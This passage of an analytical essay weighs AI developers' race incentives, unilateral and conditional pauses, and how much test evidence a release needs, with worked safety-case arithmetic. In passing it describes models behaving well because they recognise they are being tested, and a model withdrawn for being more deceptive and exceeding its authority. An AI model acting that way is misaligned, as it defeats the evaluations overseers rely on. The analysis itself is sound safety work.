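| Low exposure | A developer loses little by being careful alone (b is not too low) | No |
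| Low advantage | A developer gains little by cutting corners while others are careful (c is low) | No |
| Shared downside | All lose heavily if nobody is careful (d is low) | Yes, but it may not deter them |

Developers' public statements now give more reason for trust. Besides Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal. But Das quotes Pankit Desai, head of a cybersecurity company, who doubts that any of them will stop developing models, given the business pressure and competition from China. In the same month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. A developer can therefore have some confidence that its rivals will let outsiders test their models, but almost none that they will slow down.

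If Amodei is right, a coordinated slowdown would give every company time for safety work without losing its commercial position. But when the leaders are only months apart, a company that is careful alone can lose its lead through even a short delay. Askell and colleagues predicted that this problem would be worse when the frontrunners are close, because each has more to gain from a rival's restraint. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, shortly before Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model.

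Researchers disagree about whether a shared danger helps. In the example, a worse common disaster that reduced d from 4 to 1 would lower the required trust from two thirds to one third. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for a race that has already begun. If a catastrophe would ruin both players whoever caused it, each player's payoff includes the same loss whether that player leads or follows, so the loss cancels out when the player compares the two. Each then deploys as if the danger weren't there. This is the counterfactual argument in mathematical form, and it leads both players to deploy even when they expect the result to be worse than nothing.

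Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts and can settle on restraint if the danger exceeds the advantage of being first. The disagreement is largely about whether the other side is already certain to accelerate. Tan's result also depends on the assumption that the player who comes second gets almost nothing. That isn't true of the market in 2026, where several frontier developers earn large revenues while overtaking one another. But some developers may expect it to become true later, and they could act on that expectation now.

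The framework can also be used to test a developer's sincerity. A developer that argues the most careful company should lead ought to be willing to give up the lead to a more careful rival. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. In the break-even condition, the first term is negative for a developer that is riskier than the rival it would displace. By the same argument, that developer should stay behind, though few companies seem to apply the argument this way.

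### Whether a rival's wrong excuses one's own

Some critics would reject the argument even if its calculations were correct. An arms dealer who supplies a massacre isn't excused because a competitor would have made the sale. Mowshowitz fully rejects the defence that someone else will do the evil thing anyway. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

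Consequentialists reply that refusing to take part protects the developer's conscience while other people bear the results. Someone who decides against committing a murder saves the victim if nobody else would have killed him. But if a developer abstains and a more reckless one takes its place, the public may be in greater danger. Mowshowitz attributes a version of this reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause but doubts it will happen. Alexander worries that drawing careful people and companies out of the field would leave it to less careful ones if the pause failed.

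Mowshowitz doesn't treat the prohibition as absolute. He accepts that a cost-benefit analysis can sometimes justify doing something wrong, but says that people who do this shouldn't pretend it is innocent. I think the moral dispute can be left there, because his position also shows what the consequentialist has to prove. "Someone else would do it" establishes at most that the developer makes no difference. To justify imposing a serious risk on people who haven't agreed to it, the developer needs to show that its actions make things better, and by enough to allow for its bias in its own favor. It can't show that with terms based on guesses about rivals' plans.

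The argument also becomes circular if every developer uses it, because each cites the others as proof that the technology is coming. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. A developer whose only reason for building is that others will build should be able to answer yes, and to say what evidence would convince it that the others had stopped. If it would keep building even then, it has some other reason and should defend that reason instead.

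## Deciding whether to pause or withhold alone

A developer that can't show that its presence makes the race safer has a reason to hold back, but it has to decide how. It could stop training stronger models altogether, or stop and see whether its rivals do the same. It could put off one training run by a few weeks, or finish a model and keep it from the public. These options differ greatly in how much the developer gives up, and much of the argument about them in the autumn of 2026 was between people who had different options in mind.

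### Four ways to hold back

In an unconditional stop, a developer stops work on stronger models for as long as it thinks the danger remains, whatever its rivals do. It gives up its lead and will probably lose researchers and income as its models fall behind. This is the clearest way for a company to show that it believes its warnings, but it leaves the company with little to offer rivals if they slow down too.

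A conditional pause is a halt by one developer that ends on stated terms, for example if no rival joins by a set date. The date limits what the developer loses by stopping. Rivals that want the halt to last have to join it, but one that only wants to catch up can keep training until the date passes. Some writers use the same term for a promise to stop if others stop, or for a rule that training must halt once a model reaches a certain level of danger. In both cases, the developer keeps training until the condition is met.

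A fixed-length delay postpones a training run or a release, usually so the developer can finish particular work. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was roughly of this kind. Amodei says, in a post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), that it was meant to improve the next model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend). The developer knows in advance the least it will lose. It asks nothing of its rivals, so they learn little except that it thought the work was worth the time. But the delay may end before the work is finished.

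A developer can also withhold a finished model while continuing training and research. It loses revenue but keeps its technical lead, and may extend it by using the model internally. Rivals learn that such a model is possible, which may make them hurry. Withholding protects the public from customers who would misuse the model, but not from a model that might misbehave inside the company or from a more dangerous successor. A developer worried about those risks has to stop training.

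### The case against stopping alone

The autumn dispute began with Scott Alexander's post *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In the definition Mowshowitz quotes, its supporters believe that companies worried about alignment must stop whether or not the race continues without them. They also believe that worried employees should resign even if they work on safety, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects China to carry on. Alexander adds that they have no plan for what happens if the race goes on anyway.

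Alexander had earlier defended advocates of a pause against the charge that they wanted a unilateral one. In his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause says that almost nobody wants this, and offers to criticise anyone who does want one country to stop alone. The supporter quotes David Krueger, a speaker at pause protests, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else. By the time he wrote *Against SURA*, Alexander thought the idea of a unilateral pause was becoming popular.

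He sorts the alternatives into plan A, which is to work for a global pause, and plan C, which is everything else. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises plan C in steps. The companies most concerned about alignment first widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up.

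Alexander prefers plan A but thinks it will probably fail, and he worries that careful people and companies weaken plan C by leaving the field. He therefore wants to campaign for plan A while preparing for plan C. He thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who also believes one or more of these things: that alignment is close to hopeless under plan C, that racing is wrong in itself, that it wastes valuable time, or that resignations do a lot to win support for a pause.

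Mowshowitz says Alexander's strongest point is that plan A will probably fail. But he thinks that while every careful company stopping would ruin plan C, just one stopping might not even harm it. He expects reasonable forms of stopping to help both plans. He also agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both, but doubts that every group needs to.

Plan C also includes a pause. A lead gives a developer time for safety work only if the developer eventually slows down to use it. A developer that cites plan C as its reason for continuing should therefore be able to say when it would pause and how it would know that the time had come. If it has never prepared for a pause, outsiders have little reason to trust that it will manage to pause when its rivals are close and its next model is worth more than any before.

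### Pausing first and resuming if nobody follows

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea and had admitted this deep into his post. Irving defends pauses that are conditional or limited. In his version, a leading company announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs and, in a stricter form, also small-scale research aimed at making models more capable.

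The company defines the pause for itself. Irving thinks this is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else, because the company can fit it to its existing teams and projects and disrupt less of its other work. The company says it would like to strengthen the definition over time with other companies and countries, so that their pauses become compatible. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

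These terms address much of Alexander's complaint, because a company that keeps its staff, sells its existing models and can restart hasn't left the field to careless rivals. It still loses part of its lead, so Alexander could reply that it should get the other companies to agree before it stops. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later defence in which Alexander says his first choice is a pause by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause that the most careful companies agree among themselves.

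Irving disputes the idea that a promise to pause if others do is easier to ask of a company than a pause. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond to one another, which companies don't tend to do.

Google DeepMind is an example of this ambiguity. In a January 2026 interview, Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. He answered "I think so", and added that the coordination would be hard. Liron Shapira writes in *Special Report* that one of the company's policy leads later replied with a mocking meme to a post favouring a coordinated slowdown. Shapira complains that this leaves everyone guessing whether Hassabis speaks for the company. A rival that had promised to stop when Google DeepMind did would have to guess too. And because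 Hassabis's condition covers every company and country, a single holdout would free him from advocating a pause.

Irving's pause still has this problem, because the company must judge whether its rivals have followed. But if the evidence is unclear, the company stays paused until its deadline, whereas a company that had only promised to pause would keep training. Rivals can also respond to an actual pause instead of a prediction about what a competitor would do.

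### When a pause is worth its cost

Let q be the chance that enough rivals follow, B the gain if they do, and C the loss if they don't. The pause pays if q × B is greater than (1 − q) × C, which gives:

q > C / (B + C)

Both B and C should measure effects on the world. A developer shouldn't count its lost revenue as though the public had lost it.

Suppose B is 10. A conditional pause with a downside of 2 is worthwhile if q, the chance that rivals follow, is above 2/12, or one sixth. An unconditional stop with a downside of 10 is worthwhile only if q is above 10/20, or one half. Someone who puts q at 30% should therefore support the conditional pause and oppose the unconditional stop. This explains how Irving can agree with some of Alexander's argument and still want a company to pause.

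The developer also gets safety work done during the pause, and this counts even if nobody follows. If the work is worth S, the condition becomes:

q > (C − S) / (B + C)

| Value of the extra safety work | Chance of following needed for a conditional pause (C = 2) | Chance of following needed for an unconditional stop (C = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 45% |
| 2 | 0% | 40% |

When S reaches 2, the conditional pause is worthwhile even if no rival ever follows. It is then a fixed delay that rivals are invited to join.

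Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safe development depends on progress in building new capabilities safely, the ability to judge how risky a step is, and the ability to hold back when necessary. A pause uses the last of these, and its safety value, S, depends largely on how much it adds to the other two. Research that the staff would have done anyway adds nothing to S. Neither does their work on products, although the income from it may reduce C.

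Part of B may be temporary. In the 2023 discussion of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, one contributor warns that progress may partly catch up after a halt. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but the critical last stretch before it would be shorter. A developer that expects this should use a lower B, unless it thinks the time gained early is worth as much as the time lost later.

The chance that others follow is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose a pause works only if three rivals all join, and they decide independently. Each must then have a 55% chance of joining for the chance that all three join to reach one sixth, and a 79% chance for it to reach one half. Their decisions probably aren't independent, because the first to join would put pressure on the rest, so the chance that all three join may be higher than this calculation suggests.

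The developer should also ask what its rivals would have done if it hadn't paused. Suppose there is a 25% chance that they stop after it pauses, but a 15% chance that they would have stopped anyway and that it would then have joined them. Its pause adds only 10 percentage points, which are worth 1 when B is 10. The pause also carries a 75% chance of losing 2, an expected loss of 1.5. Unless the safety work makes up the difference, the pause loses more than it gains on average, even though 25% is well above the one-sixth threshold.

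The public evidence on q is mixed. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* considers a pause or slowdown relatively likely, and suggests that China may be more security-minded about AI than the United States, citing Xi Jinping's remark that AI must be "secure and controllable". But Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, from November 2026, reports that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators within days, but that required giving up far less than stopping would. A developer therefore has some reason to hope that one or two American rivals would join a short pause, but very little reason to expect a worldwide halt.

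### How the difficulty of alignment changes the answer

In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander says a really good version of plan C would have more than a 90% chance of working. He puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25% and reasons that it would be a little under half that in such a favourable world. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

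Mowshowitz is uncertain, but he sees several ways the chance of disaster could exceed 90%. Plan C relies on combining imperfect safety methods until AI can take over alignment research. The methods may not work, or companies may apply them badly. Even if the methods succeed, people may have no good plan for what to do with the resulting AI.

These views lead to very different values of B and C. In the comparison below, the 10% is close to Alexander's favourable case and the other risks are illustrative. The comparison assumes that the careful developer would certainly be first if it continued, and that if it stopped unconditionally, a careless rival would take the lead unless others stopped too.

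| | Alignment is manageable | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe if the careful developer is first | 10% | 90% |
| Risk if a careless rival is first | 40% | 95% |
| Risk after a general pause | 5% | 50% |
| Gain if others follow (B) | 5 points | 40 points |
| Loss from an unconditional stop if they don't (C) | 30 points | 5 points |
| Chance of following needed for an unconditional stop | 86% | 11% |
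| Chance needed for a conditional pause with a fifth of the loss | 55% | 2% |

A careful developer should rarely give up its lead if alignment is manageable, because the lead is then valuable. If alignment is very hard, the lead is worth little, since even the careful developer would probably fail. Two people who agree about how rivals will behave can therefore still disagree about whether the developer should stop, because they differ on how hard alignment is.

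Assuming that the careful developer would certainly be first favours continuing. Suppose instead that it has a one-in-three chance of being first, which is more realistic when several companies are months apart. In the manageable case, the risk is then 30% if it continues, 40% if it stops alone and 5% after a general pause. B, the risk removed by a general pause, becomes 25 points, and C, the risk added by stopping alone, becomes 10. An unconditional stop then lowers the expected risk if the chance that others follow is above 29%, rather than 86%. Alexander's argument is strongest for a company with a large and secure lead, and few companies had one in 2026.

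### Whether building is wrong in itself

The calculation doesn't settle the matter for someone who thinks that no private company may build superintelligence under present conditions. Buterin comes close to this view, arguing that plan C is effectively the same as openly nationalistic plans to win the race. In both, a group decides that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good side, and that they must therefore build it first.

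His objection draws on Alexander's own essays from the 2010s. Alexander distinguished weapons that work better for people who are right, such as honest argument, from weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Racing is the second kind, because a careless company that believes it is careful can race just as fast as a careful one. Buterin also cites Alexander's rule of treating others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A pause passes that test because it would produce a general halt if every developer copied it, though they may not.

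Alexander answers that he also favours bargaining, and that the question is what to do if it fails. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace instead imagines Mexican drug cartels arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arming itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

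The two comparisons differ in whom the better side endangers. Ukraine's army threatens the invader, whereas the second militia threatens the people it claims to protect. A careful company resembles the militia if it could lose control of its AI, or if it would gain power that nobody had agreed to give it. The first risk depends on how hard alignment is, but the second would remain even if alignment were easy.

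Anyone who accepts Pace's comparison should also be dissatisfied with Irving's pause. By that comparison, a company that resumes training because its rivals have carried on is returning to something it should never have done. The pause could still be welcome as better than nothing, but it wouldn't excuse the training that came after it.

### Designing a pause that others can believe

A pause is easiest to announce when it changes nothing. A developer can guard against making an empty pause, and against being suspected of one, by setting the terms before the pause begins.

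| Choice | What the developer should state | Sign of a pause in name only |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which training and research stop, and which continue | It halts only a run that it couldn't have started yet |
| Staff | Where the affected teams will work | They spend the time preparing the next run |
| Length | A start date and a date for review | The halt is no longer than the usual gap between runs |
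| Restart test | What rivals must do, and what safety work the developer must finish | The terms are vague, or change when the date arrives |
| Visibility | What outsiders can observe during the halt | Outsiders have only the company's word, and the next model arrives on its original date |

A company can most easily deceive itself about the scope of a pause. If it stops large training runs but continues small experiments, its researchers can save up improvements and use them all in the first run after the pause. Irving's looser version allows this. Product work raises a similar problem, because post-training that makes a model better at office tasks also makes it more capable. The company should say which kinds of training may continue and which must stop.

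Outsiders should also ask whether the company had a choice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. A company waiting for chips can describe the wait as caution. One that chose to wait could dispel this suspicion by showing that the computers and data for the postponed run were ready.

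The pause must be long enough for rivals to respond but short enough for the developer to keep a lead. Rivals in the middle of an expensive run need time to decide, so a deadline of a few days would be meaningless. But a developer that is three months ahead uses up nearly half its lead in six weeks. The open letter of March 2023, which Nautilus mentions, asked for at least six months, twice that lead, but it could do so because it addressed every laboratory at once.

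The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. A later pause gives researchers stronger models to study and to use as assistants, which is part of the appeal of plan C. But a developer that saves its only pause for the critical moment may fail to recognise that moment. With a short early pause, the company gives up less and learns which projects it can stop.

The restart test has to cover both rivals and safety. In a conditional pause meant to draw others in, the test might be whether two of three named rivals have stopped comparable training by a certain day. But if a company stopped because its safeguards had failed, as OpenAI did in September 2026, it should resume only when it has fixed the fault, even if its rivals carry on. The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* suggests something similar for countries, with red lines that start a pause and green lines that describe the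 controls they would need before ending it.

Rivals are unlikely to follow a pause they can't see. The same 2023 discussion of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* includes the objection that a halt by one company isn't credible without assurances and helps the least responsible actors. A company could offer some assurance by regularly publishing a measure of its progress. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to help pace frontier development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a steady fall means pretraining is still producing better models. But a company could improve a model through post-training without changing the base model's perplexity, or leave its newest model out of the figures.

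Computing hardware would be harder to disguise. Nautilus describes a proposal by more than two dozen researchers for chips that can run existing models but can't efficiently train new ones. The researchers want these chips for a worldwide halt of about ten years. A single company could apply the same principle during a pause by using its training computers to serve customers and letting outsiders confirm the change. This would also recover some of the revenue lost to the pause.

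A company can withhold a model in name only, by keeping it from the public but supplying it to most of its large customers, or by widening access month by month while its safeguards stay the same. It should therefore say at the start which safeguard it is waiting for. If it releases the model without that safeguard, outsiders can ask what else changed.

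## How much evidence a decision needs

A developer that has named the safeguard it is waiting for will find it harder to release the model out of impatience. It also helps to decide before testing how many failures would be acceptable for a release. Suppose a team waits until after testing to decide this. It finds three failures in 1,000 trials, two weeks before the launch. Someone points out that two of the three prompts were unrealistic and that the third failure did little harm. Both remarks may be true, but nobody would have checked whether the prompts were realistic if the model had passed every trial.

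### Fixing the standard in advance

Before testing, the developer should write down the claim it needs to establish, the risk it will accept, who has to prove what, and which findings would reverse the decision. For example, a developer might want to sell access to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs by itself. The agent is also good at finding flaws in other people's software.

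| Item | Too vague to fail | Specific enough to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent is safe | Selling hosted access to verified companies for 90 days won't help criminals shut down a hospital or similar service |
| Accepted risk | Low | Less than a 1% chance over the 90 days |
| Burden of proof | Safety staff may raise concerns | The launch team must show that the risk is below 1%, and the launch waits if the evidence is unclear |
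| Reversal | Serious problems | A tester gets working attack code past the safeguards |

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. A claim of safety is therefore incomplete until someone says how much risk is acceptable.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. If safety staff must prove a model is dangerous, an ambiguous result leads to a launch. OpenAI's leaders now favour putting the burden on the developer. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a set capability threshold. Their proposal leaves open who would enforce this. OpenAI takes a similar position on AI that improves itself without human involvement,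 which it says nobody should pursue "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

Companies can be reluctant to say what finding would stop them from releasing a model. In *Principles for the AGI race*, William Saunders describes a draft of OpenAI's safety framework from when he worked on its alignment teams. The draft defined a "Critical" level of risk, which included weapons that could kill millions, but didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model that reached it. A senior executive asked whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to deploy such a model. Saunders and several others argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing models at the two highest risk levels unless it could first reduce the risk, and the company made that commitment.

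### How the bar rises with harm and irreversibility

Let p be the chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, H the harm if the developer releases it with that flaw, and D the cost of delay if the model was fine all along. Releasing is better than waiting if p × H is less than (1 − p) × D, which gives:

p < D / (H + D)

H is larger for published weights than for a hosted release, because the developer can't withdraw them. Suppose D is 1. If H is 9 for a hosted release, the developer should release only if the chance of a flaw is below 10%. If H is 99 for published weights, the limit is 1%.

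Consent matters too. A company that signs up to try an early agent can read the warnings and keep the agent away from its important systems. If another customer uses the same agent to attack a hospital, the hospital has had no such chance to protect itself, and it gets none of the benefit. One way to account for this is to give extra weight to harm to people who never agreed to the risk.

| Act | Harm if flawed, when delay costs 1 | Highest acceptable chance of a flaw if those at risk agreed | If they didn't agree and their harm counts double |
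|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use with a quick shut-off | 4 | 20% | 11% |
| Hosted release | 9 | 10% | 5% |
| Published weights | 99 | 1% | 0.5% |

These values are illustrative, and doubling is a moral judgement that some people would find too lenient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also raises its requirements in steps. It prioritises risks of severe harm that would be instantaneous or irremediable. It requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability.

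A developer that takes an irreversible step also loses the chance to learn from a smaller one first. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, on hold while it studied behaviour and checked safeguards in smaller runs. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights could host the model for some months first to see how people misuse it.

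### What clean test results can prove

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)^1000, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.3%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

When a model passes every trial, the upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that it fails at most once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Proving that by testing alone would take about 340,000 years of continuous flight.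 Aviation engineers can supplement testing with knowledge of how parts wear out and break. Saunders thinks a theory that allows precise estimates of risk is possible in nuclear physics but probably not in AI.

An average failure rate can also understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. At a 0.3% success rate per attempt, an attacker whose attempts are independent has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 tries and a 95% chance in 1,000. The test trials also have to be independent. If the 1,000 prompts merely reword 50 different attacks, the result is closer to 50 clean trials, which only bound the failure rate at about 6%.

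### When tests don't resemble real use

The 0.3% bound applies only to uses like those in the tests. Suppose 1% of real sessions are long jobs of a kind the testers left out, and the model fails in a fifth of them. A million sessions would then include 2,000 failures that running more of the original trials could not reveal.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience in the summer of 2026. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sessions before it restored limited access. The company took this as support for deploying models gradually and learning from their use. The case supports starting with a small group, but it also means that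 the first users may encounter failures that testing missed.

Ziosi and colleagues report that language models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data, so a developer that tests mostly in English may overestimate its safeguards. They also find that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, regularly misses failures before deployment. Participants in one public competition carried out over 60,000 successful attacks on models that Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and others already had in production.

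A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 80% of the 1,000 trials as tests, and behaves well in those regardless of how it would behave in use, only the other 200 are informative. The bound on its failure rate then rises to about 1.5%, or 15,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognises every trial, the clean result is no evidence of how it behaves in use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further work. A developer that publishes a clean result should also publish how often the model recognised the tests.

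David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in October 2026 that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wants them to adopt the redundant safeguards of nuclear plants and busy airports. He criticizes OpenAI's culture and the speed of its launches, which doesn't show that any particular test result was wrong. But he knew how the company prepared its reports, and a hurried team is more likely to skip the tests that take longest.

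### A safety case for one release

A developer needs an argument to connect test results to a decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used them. The developer of the coding agent could build one as follows.

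It starts with the claim it wrote down before testing, that over 90 days the agent has less than a 1% chance of helping a criminal shut down a hospital or similar service.

Next it describes the setting. The agent runs on the developer's own computers, and only verified companies can use it. A classifier screens every request, staff monitor sessions, and the developer bans a customer after one blocked attempt at an attack. Opening the agent later to anyone with a credit card would require a new case.

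The argument breaks the claim into parts the developer can estimate. A criminal has to gain access, get a request past the classifier, and finish before the monitoring staff intervene. The developer expects 20 criminals to gain access, each with one attempt. It assumes the classifier misses 0.3% of attempts and the staff miss 10% of those that get through. To be cautious, it assumes every attack that gets past both will succeed. The risk is then 20 × 0.3% × 10%, or about 0.6%, which is below the limit.

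Each number needs evidence. The 0.3% comes from 1,000 red-team attempts, none of which got past the classifier. For the 10%, testers switched the classifier off and counted how many of their attacks the staff missed. The estimate of 20 criminals comes from records of fraud on earlier products and is the weakest of the three, because a more capable agent may attract more criminals.

Then someone outside the launch team looks for flaws in the case. She points out that a banned criminal can come back under another company's name. If each of the 20 makes ten attempts, the risk rises to about 6%. The developer responds by checking the identity of the people behind each company, which brings the estimate back to 0.6%.

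Her second objection is that the staff rely on alerts from a model trained on the same examples as the classifier, so an attack that fools one will probably fool the other. If the staff miss 80% of the attacks that get past the classifier, the risk is about 5%, five times the limit. The developer cannot answer this objection, so it delays the launch until it has built and tested a separate monitoring system. The developer would still need another safety case for the danger that the agent exceeds its instructions, because this one covers only misuse by criminals.

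### What remains unsettled about acceptable risk

The 1% limit in the example is arbitrary, and frontier AI has no agreed figure to replace it. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, the established practice is to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. In American aviation, the regulator, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

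Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. Capability is only a proxy for how likely a model is to cause harm, because the risk also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Some developers treat crossing a threshold as a reason to stop a release, while others treat it as a reason to strengthen safeguards. Many leave out the safety margin that the EU's code of practice requires. That margin should allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that people get around.

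The choice of baseline is another open problem. Some developers compare a new model's risk with that of their own previous model, as well as with that of competitors' models. If a company accepts any model up to 10% riskier than its predecessor, the risk can more than double in eight releases. Comparison with the previous model is still useful for spotting a decline in safety. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it proved more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more prone to exceed its authority. But the comparison doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra was safe enough.

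There is also no agreed way to add up different risks. A model might stay within separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation while posing too much risk overall. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to fail the whole model. They also doubt that ordinary cost-benefit analysis suits these decisions, because many of the harms are uncertain or hard to quantify. One alternative from climate planning is to test each option against many plausible futures and prefer one that does tolerably well in most of them.

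Outsiders know less about how developers approve internal use than about any other deployment decision. Ziosi and colleagues also question whether safety cases suit frontier AI. Engineers developed them for mature systems whose hazards they largely understood, and a safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of. A long and careful document may make such a danger easier to overlook. This is a good reason to distrust a finished safety case, but a developer without one faces the same unknown dangers and hasn't examined its known assumptions.

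### What OpenAI asks for before training

OpenAI extended the idea from releases to training on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

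*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of OpenAI's guidelines. The documentation should cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the developer contains the model, and how it monitors the run. Another team member then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The developer must also have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the safety case.

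These requirements cover much of what a standard needs. The training team has to make its case before going ahead, someone is assigned to challenge it, and certain events stop the run. But the requirements don't include a maximum acceptable risk, so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether it is good enough.

The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI has since partly filled that gap. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before external release. Mowshowitz isn't sure the September plan would be enough, but thinks it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

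### Overwhelming evidence and the tenfold margin

Saunders proposes a stricter standard, under which nobody should impose significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". The developer should examine costs to the rest of society, assess risks and benefits with equal rigour, and have independent people review the result. Benefits of 1.1 times the costs wouldn't justify the risk, but benefits of 10 times the costs might, if the developer is confident that its estimates aren't off by that much.

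He also ranks the kinds of evidence. Mathematical proof and a precise theory of the technology would be best, but he doesn't expect to have either for AI. A safety case that the scientific community broadly accepts, combined with testing, comes next, followed by extensive testing for dangerous abilities that finds none. The evidence is much weaker if a model has behaved dangerously and the developer has patched it without understanding the cause. Saunders considers this unacceptable where a catastrophe is possible, because nobody knows how many similar faults remain. The weakest evidence is "vibes", the impression of people who have used the system a little and noticed nothing wrong.

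Saunders's model for a justified risk is the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their colleagues' calculations showed beyond reasonable doubt that it wouldn't. Saunders thinks that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. If testers could safely repeat an AI failure, they would need about 3,000 trials without one to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. They can't run trials of a failure that would end the world, so the evidence has to come from understanding the system.

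A tenfold margin could be right even if it stopped most honest developers from ever taking a step that could do serious harm. Developers that exaggerate their benefits would carry on, so the rule might give the lead to the least honest. It would also block a release with expected benefits of 100 and expected harms of 30, which most people would call worthwhile. But if the harm estimate is too low by a factor of four, that release would do more harm than good.

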